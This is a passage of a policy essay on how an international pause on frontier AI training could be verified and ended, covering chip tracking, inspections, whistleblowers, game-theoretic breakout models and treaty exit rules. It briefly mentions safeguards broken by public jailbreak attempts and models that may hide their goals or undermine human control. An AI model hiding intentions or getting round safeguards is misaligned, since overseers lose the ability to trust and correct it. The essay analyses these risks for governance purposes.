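Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays for its work directly, even though Anthropic writes that evaluators should not depend on the company financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the unit that does the evaluations might be more worried about losing its main client. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund, and it plans to publish a proposal on government support by 15 December. Until such funding exists, the companies will decide which evaluators to admit and what to show them. OpenAI's agreements in November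 were much narrower than what Altman had promised two months earlier, which suggests that companies may offer evaluators less than they promise.

### When access ends

A company is most likely to regret having let evaluators in when they are about to report that a trigger has been met. If it cancels their access then, they can say publicly that they were shut out, which would look bad for the company, but they can no longer examine the model. National law could prevent this by requiring companies to keep the evaluators, as banks must keep their examiners, but it can't stop a government from expelling another government's inspectors.

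AI Frontiers' main precedent is the nuclear inspections in which Americans and Russians visited each other's bases for more than two decades. But a government can end such access, as Russia did when it refused in August 2022 to let American inspectors return under the New START treaty. It suspended its participation in the treaty six months later. The United States could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but it would learn much less from satellite images about what the chips inside a data centre were doing.

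After inspectors leave, their last report would not stay reliable for long. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. If inspectors found that training had stopped, the company could resume it the next morning.

AI Frontiers proposes deterrence as the fallback if China or the United States refuses inspectors access or withdraws it. The other country could cut off chip supplies, corrupt the data in training runs or attack the chips with malicious software. Export controls are familiar, but they work slowly against a country that already has the chips. Sabotage would require knowing where the forbidden training was taking place, and inspectors without access could no longer provide that information. It could also start the kind of conflict the agreement was meant to prevent.

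A better rule would treat expelling inspectors as a violation in itself, with consequences fixed in advance, so that nobody would have to prove that training had resumed. The other parties could then be released from the pause after a short, stated period. This would give a government that values the pause a reason to keep the inspectors. It would not restrain a government that has already decided to leave, so the remaining parties would want outside detection to be working before the inspectors were gone.

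## What voluntary access cannot show

Even when inspectors are welcome, they can report only on the sites and records they are shown. One forbidden training run is enough to prove a violation. If inspectors find none, they have shown only that there was no forbidden training in the places they checked, whereas a verified stop requires that nobody is training anywhere. Nuclear inspectors have faced this completeness problem for decades, and they distinguish between a declaration that is correct and one that is also complete.

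Inspections of declared sites can do little to rule out a secret data centre. Suppose a government puts the chance that a rival has one at 10%. Inspectors then spend a year at every declared site and find nothing. If those sites hold no trace of the secret one, the chance is still 10%. Now suppose the government also searches elsewhere, with methods that would find a secret data centre 80% of the time. If that search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. Declared sites do usually hold some traces, such as invoices for chips that nobody can locate, so inspecting them has some value, but even an imperfect search elsewhere can be more useful.

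The adjudicator needs evidence about only one model to find that a trigger has been met, but to find that none has been met, it would need evidence about every frontier model, including those at companies that allow no outside access.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divides verification into two tasks. Governments must check the declared uses of computing power, and they must rule out undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centres. Embedded evaluators and whole-lab inspectors can do much of this at known sites, although an outside test of OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 found gaps even there. Neither group can search for hidden sites. Prohibited work could go unseen in a participating company's undeclared compute, at developers or in states that never joined, or in research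 that needs very little computing power.

### Undeclared compute at a participating company

The most promising way to find undeclared compute is to count chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends this over searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to spot. Chips come from a narrow supply chain. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). As in whole-lab inspection, auditors would compare the makers' records with the declared chips, and any shortfall would need an explanation.

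*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are counted only in a general total for China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That is only 5% of the total, but still a large number of chips. Far fewer chips have a known location. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house just 15% of them, though it was looking only for large sites and had no power to demand records. Auditors with access to the owners' books should be able to locate many more.

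New chips are easier to track than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, governments would have to search for hidden capacity only once, at the start. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should start locating existing stockpiles now, because they could lose the option of restraining AI if the hardware becomes too hard to track.

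Chips could also help to show where they are. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. The method depends on a secret key inside each chip that identifies it, and Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem. The method also locates only chips that take part. A chip's failure to answer is suspicious but does not reveal where the chip is.

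### Developers and states outside the agreement

A country that has not signed does not have to accept inspections, but other governments can still observe it from above. Large AI data centres need cooling plants that are unusual for buildings of their size and that satellites can detect. In the one open study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that classified satellite images identified every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. It missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but below that size a data centre starts to look like any other commercial building.

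Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database built from satellite images and permits, was last updated on 23 November 2026. The method works across borders. Earlier that month, the group published a report on Huawei's Horinger data centre and what it reveals about China's lag in computing power. But an image of a building doesn't show who is using the chips or for what. The group told 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that companies sometimes keep rental deals secret and that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing. For reasons like these, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

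Electricity records have similar limits. A power company can easily see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also draw such loads. Local utilities hold the records, and a government that has stayed out of the agreement is unlikely to share them.

The risk from an undetected site depends on what its chips could do. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is realistic for training, 10,000 of them would pass the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about three days. They would need almost a year for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the size of the earlier trillion-value example. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take five weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal a site that large, but say nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Satellite monitoring is therefore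 much more useful for enforcing a ban on the largest runs than a treaty with a low limit. The limit would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model.

Intelligence services can fill some of the gap, because they intercept communications, recruit sources and follow money without anyone's permission. Baker and colleagues count intelligence gathering as one of their six main layers of verification, but note that third parties have trouble checking the results. That would be a serious drawback before an adjudicator, because an agency that has found a secret project may refuse to explain how it knows, and a rival government can easily dismiss the claim as invented.

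Even if the parties found the project, they would still have to decide how to respond. A state that never signed has broken no promise, so they could only offer it reasons to join, restrict its supply of chips, or give up the pause.

### Research that needs little computing power

Some research that improves models leaves almost no trace that a satellite or chip inventory could detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide.

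An agreement that stopped only large training runs would permit such research, and the gains would accumulate until the runs resumed. An agreement that banned it would have to rely mostly on information from people. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the most effective at exposing covert projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for interviews by giving inspectors the right to question staff. Interviews are feasible because perhaps only tens of thousands of people could do this kind of research. Scher and colleagues would extend them to the technicians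 and hardware vendors who build data centres, with international inspectors spot-checking what each country reports.

Nobody knows how well any of this would work. Baker and colleagues point out that a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A small, loyal team might never produce an informant.

The results of this research are easier to catch on large clusters. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them, and big clusters are the most likely to be monitored. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code of every training run on monitored chips for methods that were unknown before the agreement. A new method would suggest that somebody had continued the research. Testers could also look for models that had improved without explanation, though Scher would treat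 this as a reason to investigate and not as proof. Neither check covers a project that stays entirely on unmonitored chips.

Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. At 5%, a two-year pause would still allow about five weeks' worth of progress if progress fell in proportion to effort, or more than five months' worth if it fell only with the square root of effort, as in the simple model Cotra used for researchers' labour. Either rate could be tolerable in a pause of a few months, but over a decade even the lower one would allow half a year's worth of progress.

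Automation would weaken most of these methods. When AI agents do the research, a secret project has few employees who could report it or let something slip in an interview, and it needs little besides chips and a capable model. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem. If the trigger for a pause is AI taking over AI research, the pause would begin around the time whistleblowers became less useful.

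### How ready the methods are

| Method | What it can find | Readiness in late 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Chips missing from a member's declaration, and exports to non-members | Could start at once | Older chips with no known owner |
| Satellite images | Data centres above roughly 10 megawatts, in any country | In use | Cannot show who uses a site or for what |
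| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Usable where utilities cooperate | Other industries look similar |
| Location checks on chips | Whether a known chip is where it should be | Prototype | Cover only chips that take part |
| Metering on chips and devices on network cables | What a known cluster is doing | Mostly designs | No help with unknown sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Could start within months | Depend on the people involved |
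| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | In use | Hard to present as proof |

The surveys all describe the technical methods as immature. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of research before they could be used. Baker and colleagues thought people-based methods could give some assurance with little preparation, but expected that, until much more research was done, a determined state could defeat devices in or around the chips. The Oxford survey *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) was somewhat more hopeful, judging that governments could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

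Work from 2026 shows progress mainly on location checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a low readiness rating for on-chip devices that would count a chip's operations, because no working prototype exists. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes equipment, also still at the design stage, that would record a hash of all data entering or leaving a data centre, so that an auditor could later demand to see any part of it.

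The least mature technology would monitor known clusters, where inspectors can replace it. Scher and Thiergart write that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The methods for finding unknown sites are mostly old, such as accounting, satellite images and espionage, which supports AI Frontiers' view that a pause need not wait for inventions. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which could include exchanging chip inventories.

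### How breakout time limits a pause

Detection protects the other parties only if the time they take to notice a breach and act on it is shorter than the breakout time, which runs from the first breach, open or secret, to a dangerous capability. If a secret project would need eight months and the other parties would notice after five, they would have three months to agree on what they have found and act.

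The idea of breakout time comes from nuclear policy. The Iran deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, and experts could estimate that time from the number of centrifuges and the stock of uranium. Breakout time for AI depends on how many chips a party has, how good its models already are and how much unused research it has saved, all of which are harder to measure. A late trigger, which starts the pause when models are one step short of danger, leaves very little breakout time and so requires much faster detection than an early one.

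### Gan's model of a pause that runs out

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long a pause between two rivals could last. In Gan's scenario, a leading country and a follower whose AI is six months behind agree to stop improving their models while safety research continues. If the follower began cheating on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. That is twice its lag, because most of its progress had been coming from the leader's ideas and there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

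Each country compares the possible outcomes. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each side, a secret advance that succeeds is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A cheat who is found out in time gets the race, since the other side restarts its own programme. If *q* is the probability of being found out in time, cheating is worth

(1 − *q*) × 3.2 + *q* × 1.0.

Cheating is no better than keeping the agreement once *q* reaches about 32%. Monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. Cooperation can therefore hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than that. Even then, both countries may still end up racing in the model.

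The agreement becomes harder to monitor the longer it lasts. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. Nobody's models improve, and the gap between the two countries looks the same, but a follower that cheats later has more chips and catches up sooner. The monitors then have less time to reach the same 32%, so they have to work harder and cost more.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Can cooperation hold? |
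|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. Cooperation could last through month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the agreement could not start if monitoring cost twice as much. Verified safety research by both sides at the same level would extend cooperation to month 25.5, because the research makes the agreement worth more to each of them. More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement with it could hold at Gan's baseline cost.

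Delay would also make the date earlier. If the leader took two months to restart after a finding, cooperation would last only through month 10.9. Time spent arguing over the finding would have the same effect. The complaint procedure in the Iran deal could take 65 days even without extensions, so copying it would shorten a pause on these terms by about eight months.

Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring himself, and took the pace of AI development from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so month 18.9 is an illustration, not a forecast. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, that monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets, and that the leader would always need 12 months to break out successfully. The result also requires a temporary lead to be decisive, but in Gan's own calculation, a follower that overtook the paused leader would still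 lose the race to the final milestone if the leader restarted on schedule. When he used the scenario's much higher risk of catastrophe from a race, cooperation could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

The finding that the time to respond shrinks is more believable than the date, because it held in every variant that had any such time to begin with. The time shrinks because factories keep making new AI chips. An agreement that also stopped this production should largely remove that pressure, although somebody would then have to monitor the factories.

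A 32% chance of being caught also offers little protection. It is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan's does, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Even at the start, when there is most time, using the full 1.5 would give only a 49% chance of catching a cheat in time. A country that feared losing everything to a secret project would want much better odds, and by these figures it could not get them on terms both sides would accept. Outside detection that imposed little burden would therefore help a long pause more than the baseline example suggests.

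### When a pause can do without outside detection

Inspectors inside the companies could be enough for a short pause among a few developers that all want it and whose chips are already on a list. If everyone near the frontier has joined willingly, no outsider can take the lead and members have little reason to hide a run. If the chip makers' records match what inspectors count, there can be little undeclared compute. If the pause lasts only about three months, small-scale research has little time to accumulate, and a hidden site with 10,000 chips would complete only a quarter of the example run.

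A joint three-month halt by the leading American companies would come close to meeting these conditions. Their largest data centres are publicly known, and the government could demand the sales records. Chinese developers would keep working, but on Gan's assumptions a leader with a six-month advantage can stop for up to a year before its rival catches up. The companies would lose part of their lead and learn a good deal about how to run a longer pause.

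Outside detection becomes necessary when a state with many chips stays out of the agreement, when the chips unaccounted for would be enough for a frontier run, or when the pause is meant to last a year or more. It is also necessary if the agreement bans research as well as large runs, since an inspector at a declared site can't see a small group working somewhere else. Goodwill can't fill these gaps for long, because governments change and the reward for cheating grows as chips accumulate. In a two-year pause between the United States and China, neither government could rely much on a clean report from the inspectors unless both accepted the same chip inventory and intelligence services were already looking for what it left out.

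## Who decides that a pause may end

Even if every party complies with a pause, the parties must eventually end or renew it. In March 2026 Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, put a list of questions to people who want AI development to pause or stop, and Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reprinted it. Ball first supposes an agreement between the United States and China, and asks what exactly the two countries must achieve, who decides whether they have achieved it, and what happens if they disagree.

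### Why resuming is harder to justify than stopping

To end a pause, the adjudicator would usually have to make a second finding, against a different standard, because most triggers don't reverse by themselves. A model that could hack a company in July can still do so in December, so a capability threshold stays crossed for as long as anyone keeps the model. An incident can't be undone either. Only a risk estimate, or a trigger based on what other developers are doing, could reverse by itself.

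To end a pause, somebody has to show that more capable models won't do any of the things the parties fear, even when clever people try to make them, whereas starting one only takes evidence that a model can do one dangerous thing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes how quickly evidence of safety can fail. Testers spent 3,000 hours attacking one set of safeguards, and none of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases. Once anyone could take part, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

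A restart would also permit models that don't exist yet. The adjudicator would have to judge them using evidence from weaker models, and a strict pause stops anyone from training the models in between.

Joe Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that demanding something close to proof of safety before ending a pause can mislead, because waiting has risks of its own. He works at Anthropic but writes for himself. He puts the chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation at roughly 0.1% a year, and an average person's chance of dying at about 0.75% a year. Safe superintelligence might greatly reduce both. He concludes from a simple model that another year of delay is justified if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count.

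An example with invented figures shows how much that range matters. Suppose the risk is 20% when the pause begins and safety research halves it every two years. The first year of waiting removes 5.9 percentage points of risk, the sixth removes 1.0 and the seventh 0.7. A government that thinks another year's delay is justified only if it removes at least one point of risk would resume after six years, with a remaining risk of 2.5%. A government with a threshold of 0.1 points would wait 12 years, until the risk was about 0.3%. The two could agree on every measurement and still disagree for six years about whether to restart.

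### Exit terms in older treaties

Finke surveyed nine international agreements, including the START treaty on nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Paris Agreement on climate and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. None specifies an achievement that would end the whole agreement. They mostly set out how a state may leave even if the goal has not been reached.

Finke considered seven ways to relax or end an AI agreement, assuming the NATO countries and China had signed a cap on the computing power used in training. Finke graded each on four criteria, in descending order of importance: whether the condition tracks the real risk, whether it leaves states enough sovereignty, whether they can tell it has been met, and whether it has worked before. The grades are Finke's qualitative judgements.

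| Exit condition | Tracks the risk | Preserves sovereignty | Can be verified | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
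| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Parties specify the condition later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Progress in safety and preparedness is the only condition that tracks the risk well, but it has little precedent. The condition with the best precedent, a fixed time limit, tracks the risk badly. The verification grades for safety progress and incidents look generous. Safety progress is graded "medium", which is hard to defend because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Gomez and colleagues' trial of incident criteria suggests that assessors would argue about what counts as an incident. Finke adds that someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause incidents on purpose.

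Finke recommends signing a five-year agreement and leaving the exit conditions until later. A new organisation would use that time to work out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw after extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

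Finke's proposal follows the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised research first and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves faster, Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone only the exit terms. The organisation could then see how safety research goes under the limits before it sets a standard. But governments would be signing without knowing what they had to achieve, and five years is far longer than the 19 months or so that cooperation lasts in Gan's baseline example. Finke's cap would at least let models keep improving through better algorithms and data, so the parties would give up less than under a full stop.

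If the agreement had no exit clause, the general law of treaties would normally let it end only when all the parties consent. A state could withdraw on its own if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. It could also invoke an unforeseen fundamental change of circumstances. Finke suggests that one likely example is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have. But people already discuss that danger, so a government might struggle to call it unforeseen.

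### How two proposals would end a pause

Scher and colleagues want their ban to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest four conditions for lifting it:

- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
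- A globally monitored project carries out further development with caution.

Governments might add others, such as a plan for mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues leave open the details, where most of the difficulty lies. Somebody would have to choose the experts and decide how many of them can disagree before there is no consensus. Researchers would also have to build their record on models small enough to be legal, which may behave differently from the ones the ban is meant to prevent.

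The proposal favors a long halt because five years might not be enough, and because leaders could still shorten it if the problem proved easier than expected. The second reason holds only if the halt is easy to lift. The proposed council must reach consensus on its own initiatives, so either the United States or China could presumably keep the halt in place on its own.

*Coordinated Pausing* makes it easier to decide when a pause may end, because each pause begins with a particular dangerous capability. Developers analyse that capability, put precautions in place, and resume once they reach certain safety thresholds. If a model had failed a test for help with biological weapons, for example, testers could check whether new safeguards stopped that help. The method works less well for self-improvement, where nobody knows what the precaution would be. In a version with a shared auditor or a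 regulator, the same body could judge both whether a model had failed and whether the fix worked.

### Who could approve a restart

Carlsmith calls permission for the next stage of development "greenlighting" and thinks it is much easier within one country than between rivals. A national regulator can read a company's safety case, keep its secrets from competitors, and approve or reject it without building any AI itself. The United States and China have no comparable body in common. If an American developer had to explain its methods to an international panel, the US government would assume that China would learn them.

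The evaluators who found the original danger might also be able to judge whether training can restart, since they would already know the model. But they would need more access to do so. To show that a trigger had been met, they could run one model without learning how the developer trained it. A safety case for the next model would probably depend on its training methods, which are what the developer most wants to hide.

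Carlsmith considers several ways around this. The rivals could share their methods freely, but the leading country would give up whatever lead those methods provide. They could also rely on AI-assisted checks or look for more neutral evaluators, though neither arrangement exists yet. Or they could agree on a halt with no procedure for resuming, but he considers the missing procedure a serious flaw because it leaves no plan for when the halt can no longer hold.

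### One deadlock under four exit rules

Suppose the United States and China have both stopped training for two years. The American government announces that the agreed safety standard has been met because its researchers can now reliably detect hidden goals in a model. China, whose experts have seen the test scores but not the training methods, denies this. China is also some months behind, and a longer pause would help it catch up in areas the agreement doesn't cover, so nobody else can tell whether the denial is sincere.

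If the agreement has a fixed expiry date at the end of year three, neither the American announcement nor the Chinese denial changes when the pause ends. The United States only has to wait, while China must offer something in return for an extension. Developers who expect the pause to lapse will spend the last months preparing for large runs, as Finke warns, so the risk could jump on the day the pause ends.

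If the pause lasts until the adjudicator finds that the safety standard has been met, China has the advantage, because it can prolong the pause by preventing that finding, without proving that American models are dangerous. It might ask for one more test or, on a joint council, withhold its vote. An independent adjudicator could overrule China, but might need to see the American training methods first.

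If the United States and China must both vote every six months to renew the pause, training resumes when China votes yes and the United States votes no. If the pause instead continues until both vote to end it, the same votes keep it in place. With only two members, every disagreement is a tie, so the outcome depends on what the agreement says happens in a tie. A larger council would give other countries the deciding votes, but with votes on a fixed schedule, companies would know when to lobby them.

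A state can withdraw by giving notice, even if no one has settled whether it is safe to resume training. The United States, for example, could give four months' notice and leave. Treaties often require a departing state to cite extraordinary events, but the state usually judges for itself whether they have occurred. China could then keep its own pause, but it would fall further behind, so the US departure would probably end the pause for both countries.

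| Exit rule | Who has the advantage in the deadlock | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | The side that wants to resume, once the date is near | Resuming before it is safe, if research is slow |
| Set safety standard | The side that denies that the standard has been met | Pausing for too long |
| Renewal by vote, where a tie ends the pause | The side that wants to resume | Resuming too early |
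| Withdrawal by notice | The side that wants to leave, especially if it has the most chips | Resuming too early |

Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken about that long. If an outsider started building one, members would have time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. Only about a quarter of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. Such an outsider might emerge if investors funded laboratories abroad and researchers moved there. Ball asks whether governments would have to prevent this by blocking the investment and revoking researchers' passports. Democracies probably should refuse to do so, but governments that refuse will have a greater need for the option to withdraw. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

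The parties could combine two of these rules. For example, the pause could continue for the first two years unless the adjudicator found that the standard had been met, and after that lapse unless both sides renewed it. China would have the stronger position early on and the United States later, so each would have some reason to settle. The agreement could also require a party that denied the standard had been met to name a test that would change its mind.

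Ending the pause in stages would make a mistake less harmful. Finke proposes raising the computing limit step by step, and Carlsmith prefers checks before each new level of development over one long pause followed by an unrestricted race. The parties would then argue about one somewhat larger model at a time.

### Whether a pause would become permanent

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), the AI writer Matthew Barnett argues that governments would extend a temporary pause by default. He put the chance that open-ended legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years at 10% to 50%. Nobody can prove that a model isn't hiding its intentions, so a government that demands proof could wait for decades. Algorithms would also improve and chips would accumulate during the pause, and the bigger the expected jump in capabilities when the pause ended, the more reluctant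 politicians would be to end it. He cites Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which was meant to last three months and became part of a complete phase-out.

Carlsmith thinks a permanent pause is the less likely outcome. He writes that choosing never to build superintelligence "won't be an available option" because real restraints will be too imperfect. Many countries could eventually build dangerous AI, governments change and pull out of agreements, and algorithmic research is hard to police. Barnett's own argument partly supports this view. Barnett doubts that a pause could last more than a few decades without something like a global police state, because any country that broke it could become immensely rich.

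The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which Barnett also counts among those that became indefinite, collapsed in September 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States followed within weeks, and the two countries did not sign a treaty banning tests above ground until two years later. Germany's nuclear phase-out is a better precedent for a pause in one country than for one between great powers, because Germany could give up nuclear power without handing a rival a military advantage.

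The agreements in Finke's survey support the same conclusion. No country has left the Montreal Protocol or the Biological Weapons Convention, although the Soviet Union secretly broke the latter. Limits on great powers' main weapons have not lasted as well. Japan gave notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and New START has expired. A pause on frontier AI would be much more like these weapons limits, so I expect it to end early rather than become permanent.

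Ending a pause early is harmful mainly if nobody has learned anything by then. The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty shows how military pressure could end a pause early. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states, and Russia could not make him stay in it. Commercial pressure might work less openly. Finke expects companies to put great effort into satisfying the letter of an exit condition, whatever its purpose.

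The AI researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *AI pause the case for ASAP*, argues that a first pause would make later ones much easier, because the machinery would exist and people would know that it could work. If she is right, governments could end a pause on less than perfect evidence, since they could pause training again. One reader disagreed, pointing to the Covid restrictions, which left behind a political opposition that has had years to organise. Another gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one less likely. A third reported that the instructor of an AI safety course opposed a pause partly because nobody had said what would lift it. Vague exit terms may therefore also keep a pause from starting.

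Carlsmith expects the first few years of extra time to be the most valuable for alignment research, and wants any pause to allow this research on real AI systems. The agreement could therefore reserve computing power for safety research from the first day and require the parties to publish results every few months. If one party withdrew after a year, the others could still use the findings published by then.
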